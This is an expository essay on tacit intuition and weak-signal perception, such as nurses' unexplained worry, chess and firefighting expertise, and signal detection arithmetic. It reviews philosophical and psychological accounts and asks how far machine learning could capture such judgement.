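# Tacit Intuition and Weak-Signal Perception: Whether AI Systems Can Capture Them, and What Would Be Lost If They Cannot

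## What intuition, tacit knowledge, weak signals and formalising mean

Experienced people in many occupations notice that something is wrong, promising or about to change before they can give a reason. Philosophers, psychologists and management researchers have studied this ability under several names, and computer scientists now ask whether a machine could acquire it.

For example, a hospital nurse starts her shift and looks in on a patient who had an operation two days ago. His heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen level are all normal, but she is worried. When a colleague asks why, she says he is a bit paler than yesterday and doesn't seem himself, then adds that she can't really put her finger on it. She has to decide whether that is enough to call a doctor to the bedside.

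This nurse is invented, but her situation is common. In *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) reviewed 18 studies of what makes ward nurses worry, and found that worry arises both with and without changes in vital signs. They reduced 170 descriptions to 37 signs in ten groups. Nurses could chart some of these signs, such as noisy breathing, clammy skin or new pain, but not others, such as a look in the patient's eyes or simply knowing that something is wrong. Most of the studies with qualitative data reported this unexplained knowing, but none of the five studies that analysed emergency calls did. The nurses who made those calls probably felt much the same, and the paperwork probably recorded only what they could name.

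Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person shows in actions or judgements but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the idea its best-known form in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". An intuition is a judgement or impression that comes without conscious reasoning, whatever its source and whether or not it is right. If a nurse senses that a patient is deteriorating and he goes home well the next morning, she had an intuition, but she did not know that he was deteriorating.

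Many writers treat intuition and tacit knowledge as the same thing. Carter's *Intuition in the Age of AI* describes intuition as a way of knowing something before anyone can express it in words or code. Calling it knowing makes intuition correct by definition, which is a problem because how often intuitions are correct is one of the main questions in dispute. Douw and colleagues quote a safer definition from the nursing theorist Patricia Benner, "a judgment without a rationale", which leaves open whether the judgment is correct.

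A cue is any feature of a situation that carries information about what is happening or will happen, such as the patient's pallor or restlessness. A weak signal is a cue, or a pattern of cues, that carries only a little information about an outcome and that people easily mistake for noise. Pallor is a weak signal because most pale patients are fine. Other occupations have their own terms for responding to cues. Radiologists speak of the gist of an image, the overall impression that an expert forms within about half a second. Scientists speak of research taste, meaning skill in choosing problems and experiments and in interpreting results when no rule gives the answer.

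### Where the term "weak signal" comes from

The phrase "weak signals" has one history in management and another in the psychology of perception. Igor Ansoff, a theorist of corporate strategy, introduced it to managers after the oil crisis of the 1970s. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) pointed out that most of the firms caught by the crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems, the lack of which commentators had blamed for earlier corporate disasters. He argued that a firm that waits for information good enough to plan with will be surprised repeatedly, while a firm that accepts vague information has nothing specific to plan around. His solution, which he developed over the following decade, was a graduated response, in which a firm starts with cheap measures that keep its options open and makes larger commitments as the information becomes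 clearer.

Ansoff's concept originally lacked an accurate definition, as Holopainen and Toivonen observe in *Weak signals*, and later researchers proposed too many. Van Veen and Ortt (2021), in *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, reviewed 152 papers and found 68 descriptions of a weak signal, the most popular of which occurred only five times. They propose measuring weakness as distance from the perceiver's frame of reference. Their example is Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who saw a video of the first iPhone launch and dismissed the phone as too expensive and inconvenient. The launch was easy to notice, but Ballmer did not know about the subscription model through which people would get the phone, so he had nothing to connect the launch with.

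The psychological use grew out of radar, where an operator had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or just noise. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall of the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group worked out the mathematics of an ideal detector in the 1950s. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, applied this approach to people looking for flashes of light against a uniform background. An older school had assumed that people can tell two sensations apart only if they differ by more than a fixed ratio. Peirce and Jastrow had tested that assumption in *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885). John Swets later helped apply the newer theory to medical diagnosis, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*. Ansoff may also have drawn on radar, since the handbook *Weak Signals for Strategic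 Intelligence* traces his phrase to a radar metaphor.

The two uses still differ a good deal. In a detection experiment, the observer knows what she is looking for, the signal appears many times, and the experimenter knows on every trial whether it was there, so he can calculate how weak it is. Ansoff's manager faces a change that may happen once, in a form nobody has described, and can tell only in hindsight whether an early sign meant anything. Nobody can compute a success rate for spotting a single oil embargo. The nurse's case is in between. Each patient may deteriorate in his own way, but enough patients deteriorate across a hospital for someone to count how often she was right.

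### Signal detection, step by step

Suppose the nurse's worry about each patient ranges from none to extreme. Patients who are about to deteriorate worry her more on average than other patients do, but the levels of worry in the two groups overlap. She therefore has to pick a level, her criterion, above which she calls the doctor.

Four things can then happen. If the patient deteriorates, it is a hit if she called and a miss if she didn't. If he stays well, it is a false alarm if she called and a correct rejection if she didn't. Her hit rate is the share of deteriorating patients she calls about, and her false-alarm rate is the share of the other patients she calls about.

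The hit rate alone is a poor guide to skill. As Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*, a falling hit rate may mean that an observer has become worse at telling signal from noise, or only that she has become more reluctant to report a signal. False alarms distinguish the two explanations, because they rise if her discrimination has got worse and fall if she has only become more cautious.

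Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures discrimination separately from caution. It is the distance between the average impression that signal cases make and the average impression that noise cases make, in standard deviations. The usual estimate is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of zero is chance.

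Take an invented ward with 10,000 patient-days, of which 15 end in a transfer to intensive care. The same nurse, with a d′ of 2, could set her criterion high or low:

| | Calls only when very worried | Calls when slightly worried |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 15 | 6 | 12 |
| Misses | 9 | 3 |
| False alarms, out of 9,985 | 121 | 1,232 |
| Correct rejections | 9,864 | 8,753 |
| Hit rate | 40% | 80% |
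| False-alarm rate | 1.2% | 12.3% |
| d′ | −0.25 − (−2.25) = 2.0 | 0.84 − (−1.16) = 2.0 |
| Share of calls that are right | 4.7% | 1.0% |

Her skill is the same in both columns, but doctors on the ward would probably think it was worse in the right-hand one, where they make about a hundred unnecessary trips to the bedside for each patient who needs them.

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance performance gives an AUC of 0.5. If impressions of both kinds of case follow normal curves of equal width, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUC of 0.92.

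The bottom row of the table looks bad because the base rate, which is how common the outcome is before anyone considers a signal, is only 0.15%. A call multiplies the odds of a transfer by the likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For the stricter criterion that ratio is about 33, but the starting odds are so low that a transfer is still unlikely after a call. On a ward where one patient-day in ten ended in intensive care, 79% of the same nurse's calls would be right under the same criterion.

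The base rate and the AUC in this example come from *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), in which nurses on four Mayo Clinic units scored their worry about every patient from 0 to 4, over 31,159 patient-shifts. The risk of transfer to intensive care was 0.15% per patient-day overall, 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a score of 4. The AUC for transfer within 24 hours was 0.92 when the researchers grouped the scores into three levels and 0.96 with all five. The scores were therefore highly informative, even though most patients with the highest score were not transferred.

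These figures probably overstate the invented nurse's ability, for two reasons. The Mayo nurses scored all their patients, including those whose vital signs were plainly bad. They also nearly always contacted a doctor or other clinician when their worry rose, so some transfers may have happened partly because a nurse was worried.

### Four senses of "formalise"

People who ask whether intuition "can be formalised" may mean any of four things: stating it as explicit rules, training a model to learn it, using it as a training objective, or measuring it with an evaluation. Formalising the nurse's worry is a different problem in each case.

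**Explicit rules.** Success would mean a written set of conditions that a newcomer, or a simple program, could apply to pick out the same patients. Hospitals use such rules to summon a rapid response team, a group of clinicians who treat suddenly worsening patients. Most of the rules are fixed limits on vital signs, which would not trigger a call for the patient in the example. Many hospitals therefore add the nurse's worry as a criterion for when other clinical markers do not indicate deterioration, although *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) notes that what it means to worry is not always clear. "Call if the nurse is worried" is an explicit rule, but it still relies on the nurse to recognise which patients are deteriorating. The 37 signs that Douw and colleagues collected are more specific, but a beginner could not do much with "does not look right".

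The reasons nurses give may also not be the ones they acted on. Nurses use changes in vital signs to "package" deterioration for doctors, according to the review *What factors influence ward nurses' recognition of and response to patient deterioration?* Someone who wrote rules from those conversations might learn how nurses persuade doctors but little about how they notice deterioration.

**A learned model** comes from a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers on many examples until its outputs match the right answers, without anyone having to state a rule. The model would succeed if it flagged the patients the nurse would flag, as early as she would, with no more false alarms. If developers use her worry scores as the right answers, the model will copy her mistakes along with her insights. If they instead use outcome labels, which record what actually happened to each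 patient, the model may do well by a method unrelated to hers.

Either way, the model can only use the data it receives. If no one records the patient's colour, the model needs some other trace of it, and one trial has tested a system that looks for nurses' concern in their record-keeping. In the vision paper *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, Yuan (2026) connects Polanyi's tacit knowledge with Ansoff's weak signals and suggests that experts' tacit signals may become partly computable without fixed rules. Someone would still have to build and test the systems Yuan proposes.

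A **training objective** is a score that a training process pushes a system to raise. It would succeed if a system trained to raise the score got better at noticing sick patients, and kept getting better however much it was trained. But the score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really want. Transfer to intensive care is an obvious but imperfect proxy for deterioration. In the Mayo study, independent reviewers confirmed 380 deteriorations, but there were only 76 transfers. A system whose advice doctors followed could also raise its score by recommending unnecessary transfers.

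Developers who have no suitable outcome to count often use a reward model. They show people pairs of outputs, train a model on people's choices, and use that model's score to train another system. For example, experienced nurses might compare pairs of draft warnings about a patient. The reward model would have to capture what makes a warning good, rather than what makes it sound as if an experienced nurse wrote it.

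**An evaluation** measures how good a judgement is without explaining how anyone reached it. This has largely succeeded already for the nurse. Romero-Brufau and colleagues evaluated nurses' judgements with just a five-point form and a record of what happened next. Reviewers confirmed 79% of the deteriorations flagged by nurses with more than a year in the job and 68% of those flagged by newer nurses. The reviewers examined only flagged cases, so these percentages don't show what share of all deteriorations the nurses caught. The researchers say they cannot tell how much of the accuracy came from intuition and how much from conscious analysis.

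Success in one sense is therefore weak evidence of success in the others. The Mayo team measured worry well but produced neither a rule to teach nor a model to run. The vital-sign limits are fully explicit, yet they miss the patient. A model might agree with the nurse over thousands of shifts without its developers knowing what it was responding to. The same model might still be a bad objective for another system to optimise, because agreement with the nurse on ordinary patients may not hold once that system searches for whatever earns a high score. Where outcomes arrive decades late or never, developers can train a model to imitate an expert but cannot check whether the expert was right.

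The three main views differ on how far such efforts can go. The first is that intuition is learned pattern recognition, which machines can acquire as people do, given enough experience and feedback. The second is that some tacit knowledge depends on having a human body or belonging to a human community, so a system without them will always lack it. The third is that explicit statistical methods generally predict better than intuition, which would leave much less worth capturing than experts tend to think.

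## Rival accounts of what an intuition is

Suppose a doctor examines the nurse's pale patient and explains to her why nothing is wrong. She trusts the doctor and now believes the patient is fine, but the patient still looks wrong to her whenever she walks past the bed. Some philosophers would say that this impression is her intuition, and that it has remained after she stopped believing something was wrong. Others would say that there is no separate intuition, only a belief she has given up or a lingering temptation to return to it. Psychologists have mostly asked how such impressions arise, and whether people are really unaware of what produces them.

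### Seemings and beliefs

David Lewis gave the simplest account in 1983, when he wrote that our intuitions are "simply opinions". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012), the main attraction of this view is that it doesn't add a new kind of mental state, since everyone already accepts that people have beliefs. Many psychologists narrow the view a little and count as intuitions only beliefs that a person has not consciously inferred from other beliefs.

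A claim can still seem true to someone who knows it is false. George Bealer gives an example from set theory. It seems obvious that for any condition, such as being red, there is a set containing all and only the things that meet it. But there can be no set of all the sets that do not contain themselves, because it would contain itself if and only if it did not. Bealer therefore does not believe the general principle, but he reports that it still seems true to him. Chudnoff (2011), in *What Intuitions Are Like*, compares this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one of two equal lines looks longer even to someone who has measured them. Many philosophers take such illusions as a good reason not to equate seeing with believing, and Chudnoff thinks the same reasoning shows that intuition should not be equated with belief.

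Peter van Inwagen suggests that some intuitions are tendencies that make a belief attractive without leading us to accept it. This allows for intuitions that a person rejects, and it is still economical, as Manning notes of such views. Timothy Williamson says that when he considers the principle about sets, he finds a conscious inclination to believe it, which he resists because he knows better, but no further "seeming".

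Perhaps Bealer has the inclination too but mistakes resisting it for not having it. Chudnoff replies that if the inclination is unconscious, it cannot be Bealer's intuition, because his intuition is conscious. If it is conscious, Bealer ought to notice it, and anyone who thinks he has missed it needs to explain how. Chudnoff adds that he knows what being inclined to believe something is like. He was sometimes inclined to think the US Senate would pass a decent health care bill, and considering a false but tempting claim about sets feels nothing like that.

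Both sides rely on introspection, and their reports conflict. Nimtz (2010) even takes the cases of intuition without belief to support the view that an intuition is either a belief or an inclination to believe. The cases seem to refute Lewis's simple version, but not van Inwagen's.

Bealer, Michael Huemer and Chudnoff also have a positive reason for thinking that a seeming is a state of its own. Bealer describes considering one of de Morgan's laws, an elementary principle of logic. At first it seems neither true nor false, but after a moment's reflection it "just seems true". Chudnoff compares such moments with sight, using a case from John Foster in which a blindfolded clairvoyant can tell that the wall in front of him is red by concentrating on it. The clairvoyant gets the same information as someone who sees the wall, and just as directly, but he lacks the impression that the wall is there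 before him. Chudnoff thinks that intuitions can give a similar impression to the one that sight gives. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his example in a later book is the intuition that two circles can have at most two points in common. A person who pictures the circles seems to be aware of what makes the claim true.

These descriptions fit the nurse badly. Hunt explains that Bealer separates intuitions from hunches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets aside the intuitions of nurses, firefighters and chess players as a different kind of state, though it allows that someone with the right training might have a perceptual experience that a child is ill. McGahhey and van Leeuwen's account in *Interpreting intuitions* fits her better. They argue that many intuitions, including philosophers' own, are murky feelings and twinges with no definite content, which a person then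 has to interpret. If they are right, the nurse's skill consists of having the twinge and interpreting it. A model trained on her written judgements would then learn only from her interpretations.

A machine could meet Lewis's or van Inwagen's standard fairly easily if we credit machines with beliefs or inclinations. A system that rates a patient's risk as high without deriving the rating from stated premises has something like an uninferred opinion. To have a seeming, it would need conscious experience, which nobody can establish from the accuracy of its output.

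Whether a machine has intuition experiences hardly matters on a hospital ward, because staff can count how often the system was right. It may matter a good deal in ethics or the foundations of mathematics, where no outcome will ever show whether a judgement was right. Chudnoff believes that intuition experiences are our basic source of justification for beliefs about abstract matters. If he is right, a machine without them might reproduce people's verdicts on what is wrong or impossible, but its agreement would add no independent support to those verdicts. Defenders of the view that intuitions are beliefs must find the justification elsewhere, perhaps in a record of reliable judgement, which a machine could also have.

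### Implicit learning

Implicit learning, as Dienes and Berry (1997) use the term, leaves a person with knowledge that is difficult to express. Arthur Reber began the best-known line of experiments on it in the 1960s. In a typical one, people study strings of letters, such as MTTVRX and VXVT, generated from an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters may follow which. They then judge whether new strings obey the rules. Most people do better than chance but cannot state the rules. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously abstracted the grammar, which would make the task a laboratory example of Polanyi's claim that we can know more than we can tell.

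Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, suspected that people do something much simpler and just remember which pairs of letters they have seen. They tested this in three experiments with 264 first-year psychology students. In the first, 59 students spent ten minutes studying 20 whole strings, while another 30 studied only a list of the letter pairs in those strings. The whole-string group did better overall, partly because the pairs group had no way of knowing how a string should begin. When test strings that began with a forbidden letter were left out, the whole-string group scored 59.3% and the pairs group 61.0%. Nobody could work out a complex grammar from isolated pairs, so the students could evidently get typical scores without one.

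The next experiment used two kinds of faulty string. Some contained a pair of letters that never occurs in the grammar, and others contained only permitted pairs, with one in the wrong place. Perruchet and Pacteau subtracted the percentage of correct strings that students rejected from the percentage of faulty strings they rejected, so guessing would score zero. The students scored 19.6 on the forbidden pairs but only 7.0 on the misplaced ones. The 7.0 was still higher than the score of students who had studied random strings, so the first group had learned a little more than which pairs were allowed.

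Finally, 58 students studied the strings and then rated how sure they were of having seen each of the 25 possible pairs. Perruchet and Pacteau used these ratings to simulate students who reject any string containing a pair they do not recognise. The simulated students scored 18.9 on the first experiment's test, where the real students had scored 17.2. People who could not have described the grammar therefore had the knowledge needed for the task. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, likewise found that people's judgements of isolated parts of strings were enough to account for how they classified whole ones.

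This doesn't quite show that the knowledge was conscious when students used it. Recognising a pair on a list is easier than recalling it unprompted, and a vague sense of familiarity could guide both the ratings and the sorting. There is also evidence that people learn things without knowing they have. The survey *Unconscious knowledge* quotes an experiment in which people who said they were literally guessing classified 65% of strings correctly. In *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars*, people often picked the string that followed the rules even when they were trying to pick the one that broke them. This also happened with rules linking distant elements, which memory for adjacent pairs could not explain.

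Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, gives a reason for caution about results of the first sort. Any test of awareness contains some error. If a researcher selects the people or answers that show no awareness, some will have been selected by chance, and a second test would show that those people knew something after all. Their success would then look unconscious when it was not. The 65% figure is open to this objection because it counts only the answers that people called guesses. Measuring response times might avoid the need to ask people anything, but the three experiments of that kind in *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning* failed to detect any learning of the grammar. Some unconscious learning probably occurs, but Reber's original task is weak evidence that people abstract complex rules unconsciously.

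This is the easiest account for a machine to satisfy. The machine needs examples and some way to store their regularities, but it doesn't need a feeling or even a rule. Perruchet and Pacteau themselves cite simulations in which neural networks behave as if they were following rules, although the networks never abstract those rules.

Their simulation also bears on the question of explicit rules. A one-line rule, "Reject any string with an unfamiliar pair of letters," roughly reproduced the average score of people who could not explain what they were doing. Researchers had been looking in people's reports for the grammar, which was the wrong rule. The same may be true of experts, whose failure to state the correct theory of their subject does not prove that they rely on anything complicated. However, judging strings made from five letters is much simpler than making decisions on a hospital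 ward, and matching an average score is easier than matching each decision.

### Bodily feeling as a guide

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that good decisions often depend on somatic markers. A somatic marker is a bodily state, or the brain's representation of one, that a person has come to associate with an option because of how similar choices turned out. When she considers the option again, the marker pushes her toward it or away from it, sometimes without her noticing.

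Most of the argument about this idea concerns a card game, the Iowa gambling task. A player takes 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card from decks A and B wins $100, and every card from decks C and D wins $50, but some cards also carry a loss. Over ten cards, the losses total $1,250 in deck A or B and $250 in deck C or D. So although A and B offer larger wins, they lose the player an average of $25 a card, while C and D earn her $25.

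*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), by Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues, reported the result that made the game famous. The researchers stopped the game after 20 cards and then after every ten to ask players what they knew and how they felt about it. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by card 50 and could explain it by card 80. Before they had the hunch, they were already beginning to choose the good decks, and their skin conductance rose slightly, a sign of sweating, when they were about to take a card from a bad one. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, never developed this anticipatory response and kept choosing the bad decks, even when they had worked out which ones were bad.

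Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, thought the original questions had been too vague to bring out what players knew. They put those questions to 20 students and got much the same pattern as before. They asked another 20 to rate each deck, estimate what it paid and lost, and name the deck they would choose if they had to stay with one. Each time the game was interrupted for questions, starting after card 20, most of these students could identify one of the two decks with the best net results so far. The students reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it, and nearly all who were choosing well could give figures that justified the choice.

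Maia and McClelland acknowledged that players may have had the knowledge without using it, or may have drawn on a single store of memories for both their choices and their answers. *Performance Under Stress* points out that asking for estimates every ten cards might also make people reason more than they otherwise would. However, the two groups of students did not differ significantly in how well they played. Despite these caveats, Maia and McClelland's findings largely undermined the main evidence that good choices came before conscious knowledge.

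Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that their theory had never depended on players being unaware. They said it was about emotional signals, conscious or not, and that the best evidence for it was the patients who knew which decks were better and still chose badly. Maia and McClelland had suggested that these patients might instead have trouble giving up a choice that used to work, since the bad decks start well and one of them pays out nine times before its first loss. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards to remove that early advantage, such patients played about as well as healthy people. Bechara and colleagues answered that giving up a choice itself requires an emotional "stop" signal. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any failure to change course could then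 be attributed to a missing marker.

Other studies also cast some doubt on the skin-response evidence. Tomb and colleagues found that players sweated more before choosing the good decks in a version of the game where those decks had the larger wins and losses, so the response may reflect the size of the stakes. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured knowledge and skin response together in 32 people. Most had enough knowledge to guide their choices after about 40 cards, and before that point their anticipatory responses did not differ between good and bad decks.

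In *Sweating the small stuff*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) combined the available studies of healthy players. Across 15 studies, the correlation between anticipatory skin response and performance was 0.22, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The difference in skin response between good and bad decks, from eight studies, was smaller (r = 0.10), and they thought it likely that journals had favoured positive results. The experiments in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* also failed to support the theory. The question remains open, and *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a recent review, still presents both an emotional and a cognitive explanation.

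If Damasio is right, a machine with intuition would need a signal that it has learned from past outcomes and that changes what it does next. It might not need a body, since he allows for an "as-if" loop in which the brain represents a bodily state without producing it. A program that kept a running average for each deck and avoided those with low averages would do the same job in this game, without feeling anything. Some of the patients could name the bad decks but kept taking cards from them, so someone who evaluated a machine only by asking it questions could miss the same fault.

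### Fast thinking and unconscious thought

Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularised a more general account. Kahneman divides thinking into System 1, which is quick, automatic and effortless and produces intuitions, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and effortful. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, and they need System 2 to work out that it costs five.

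Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected in 2009 that these features don't reliably go together, and David Melnikoff and John Bargh made the same objection in 2018. A skilled typist, for instance, types quickly and with little effort, but she does it on purpose and knows what she is typing. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, who defend the distinction, replied to earlier critics in 2013 that intuitive thinking is typically fast but is defined by making no demands on working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they reason with it.

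Bence Bago and Wim De Neys found that people who solve the bat-and-ball puzzle have often given the right answer from the start, under time pressure, without needing slow thinking to correct a first mistake. Some intuitions also arrive slowly. Chudnoff's *In Search of Intuition* (2019) describes hard-won intuitions that take deliberate effort, and others that a novice has only because an expert guided her to them.

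Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues made the bolder claim in 2006 that people make better complex decisions when they stop thinking about them. Their volunteers read descriptions of four imaginary cars, one of which had the most good features. Some then thought about the choice for four minutes while others solved anagrams. When each car had twelve features, those who had solved anagrams picked the best car more often. Dijksterhuis credited this to unconscious thought that continued while they worked on the anagrams.

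Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 399 people in 2015 and found no advantage for the distracted group. A 2011 meta-analysis, co-written by Dijksterhuis, had found a benefit on average, but when Nieuwenstein's team pooled the published studies, the positive results came from small samples. People may form an impression of each car as they read, in which case four more minutes of thought or distraction would change little. There is therefore no good reason to build a machine that imitates a period of unconscious deliberation, or to advise a worried nurse to distract herself before she decides.

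Fast thinking in Kahneman's sense is easy for machines. An image classifier gives its answer in one pass, and a language model can answer at once or write out its reasoning first. If Evans and Stanovich are right that slow thinking is distinguished by its need for working memory, the nearest equivalent in a machine is whether it has to store and reuse intermediate steps. But an answer can be fast, involve no intermediate steps and still be wrong, like "ten cents" in the bat-and-ball problem. Herbert Simon, who defined intuition as recognition, offered an explanation of why some people's fast answers are better than others'.

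## The view that intuition is learned recognition, which machines can acquire

In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, imagines an expert cook whose friend asks how long a dish should stay in the oven. The cook answers promptly, then adds that she has no systematic rules and just uses her intuition, which comes from experience. Simon thinks she has described the process correctly, and he writes that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In his account, a cue in the situation gives her access to information in her memory, and that information provides the answer.

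Simon compares intuition with recognising a friend. We do it at once, but we don't know which features we rely on, and we couldn't describe the friend well enough for a stranger to pick them out. Few people conclude from this that science can't explain face recognition. If Simon is right, the worried nurse has recognised a kind of patient she has met before, and a newcomer notices nothing because he has no such patients in memory.

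### Chess players and fire commanders

Much of the early evidence came from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters and grandmasters placed about 93% of the roughly 25 pieces correctly, while players just below master level managed about 72%. When researchers scattered the pieces at random, the stronger players lost most of their advantage, so they did not simply have better memories.

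Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, studied what stronger players remember. They asked three players, ranging from a master to a novice, to rebuild chess positions, sometimes with the original in view and sometimes after seeing it for five seconds. They used the players' glances at the board and long pauses to infer which pieces each player had taken in as one unit, or "chunk". They suspected that the master had an ordinary short-term memory but filled it with larger chunks. Later estimates put the number of chunks a master knows at around 50,000.

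Three players is a very small sample, and some details of the theory turned out to be wrong. For example, *Five Seconds or Sixty?* notes that masters can recall several boards shown one after another, which is hard to explain if the chunks are held in ordinary short-term memory. Simon and Fernand Gobet later revised the theory to allow for larger patterns, but they kept the idea that masters recognise familiar arrangements.

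Simon relied on fast play for evidence that players use recognition to find good moves as well as to remember positions. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, he says that a grandmaster who has to move very rapidly almost always still plays at master level, although there is hardly time to do more than react to the first cues on the board. He still thought analysis was useful, since the same player does better with time to think.

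Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco looked for the same thing in firefighting. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), a report for the US Army, they interviewed fire commanders about unusual incidents that had called for expertise, and examined 156 decisions. They found signs that the commander had compared two or more options side by side in fewer than 12% of these decisions. In over 80%, the commander had recognised the situation as typical of some kind and taken the usual action for it.

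Klein's team called their account the recognition-primed decision model. A commander arrives and recognises, say, a kitchen fire that has not yet spread. Recognising it gives him a realistic goal, the cues worth watching, an expectation of what should happen next and a usual course of action. If he has time, he imagines carrying out that action in this building. If he foresees a problem, he adjusts the plan, and if he can't fix it, he moves on to the next most typical action. He takes the first plan that seems good enough, without ranking the alternatives. If the fire then behaves unexpectedly, he has to reconsider what kind of fire it is.

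Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* retells the best-known case. A lieutenant's crew twice sprayed water on a fire in the corner of a living room, with no effect. He noticed that the room had become much hotter and quieter, and ordered everyone out "without knowing why". A minute after they had regrouped outside, the floor collapsed. Klein later explained that the main fire was in a basement below them, where the water couldn't reach it and the floor muffled its noise. The lieutenant did not suspect this, but he only needed to recognise that a living-room fire should not behave this way.

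The percentages come from commanders' recollections, so brief comparisons may have gone unreported. The study also does not show how often the commanders were right. Kahneman and Klein later agreed that such intuitions deserve trust only where the environment is regular and people have the chance to learn its patterns.

### Why an accurate recognition can be impossible to state

The lieutenant's cues were strong, and Klein could identify them later. Many weak cues can also add up to a useful judgement, even if none would persuade anybody on its own.

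Suppose a nurse responds to 20 signs that are independent of one another. On each sign, patients who are about to deteriorate score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average than other patients. Each sign then has a d′ of 0.2 and an AUC of about 0.56, which is little better than chance. Now suppose she adds the 20 scores together. The gap between the two groups grows to 20 × 0.2 = 4. The random variation grows more slowly, because independent errors partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is √20, or about 4.47. Therefore

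d′ = 4 ÷ 4.47 ≈ 0.89,

which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.74. With 100 such signs, d′ would be 2.

If a colleague asks this nurse for her reason, she can mention any of the signs, and he can fairly reply that plenty of healthy patients have it too. She may not even know which signs she is using. But she can learn to make a useful judgement long before anybody could justify its parts. Suppose she has seen only 25 patients deteriorate, along with a great many who did not, and she weights each sign by the average difference she has seen. Her estimate for each sign would typically be off by about 0.2, which is as large as the true difference, and about three of the 20 would point the wrong way. Her weighted total would still have a d′ of about 0.6. A researcher would need roughly 400 patients in each group to have a good chance of confirming just one of the signs.

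Weak signs are worth adding only to the extent that they carry separate information, and real signs are rarely independent. For example, a pale patient is also more likely to be sweating. If every pair of signs had a correlation of just 0.1, the 20 together would give a d′ of about 0.53, and adding more signs could not raise it above 0.63.

The arithmetic shows that such a skill is possible, but not that nurses work this way. Some of their unstated knowledge is easier to identify. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied 22 experienced nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests confirmed them. According to *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, the researchers identified a range of cues the nurses used, including some that were not yet in the nursing literature.

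### Learning from examples instead of rules

Simon thought that computers could recognise things using "productions", rules of the form "if these symptoms are present, consider this diagnosis". But a programmer can write such a rule only if somebody can say what belongs after the "if". In 2014 the economist David Autor called this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox". He used it to explain why computers had taken over bookkeeping and routine assembly, where people could write down the steps, while people still did many jobs that depend on common sense and judgement. Autor saw two ways round it. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until the machine needs little judgement, as they do in a warehouse built for robots, or they can let the machine learn from examples.

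A very small neural network could learn the nurse's 20 signs as follows. It multiplies each of a patient's scores by a weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the total into a probability of deterioration. The weights start out random. After each patient, the training procedure changes every weight by

step size × (outcome − predicted probability) × score,

where the outcome is 1 if the patient deteriorated and 0 if he did not. Suppose the network gave a 10% risk to a patient who scored 1.5 on pallor, and he deteriorated. With a step size of 0.01, the weight on pallor rises by 0.01 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.0135. Had he stayed well, it would have fallen by 0.0015. After enough patients these pushes roughly balance, with every weight close to 0.2, which is the best weighting for this example.

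Larger networks have layers of such sums, with another operation between the layers that lets them learn combinations of inputs. For example, a network might learn to give weight to restlessness only if the patient was calm the day before.

Language models learn in much the same way, except that the right answer is the next word of a text, so nobody has to label anything. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, gives the example of a geometry textbook with one symbol hidden in the middle of a proof. A reader who knows some geometry and has the previous page can be almost certain what the symbol is, but someone who knows only which symbols are common cannot. He concludes that a system very good at predicting the next word must have some sort of understanding.

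Texts may also carry knowledge that their authors didn't intend to convey. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that human proofs keep traces of where the author struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. He considers this one of the main ways a field passes on its tacit knowledge. A model trained on those papers could pick up the same traces, though the sociologist Harry Collins doubts that people can learn everything a community knows without taking part in it.

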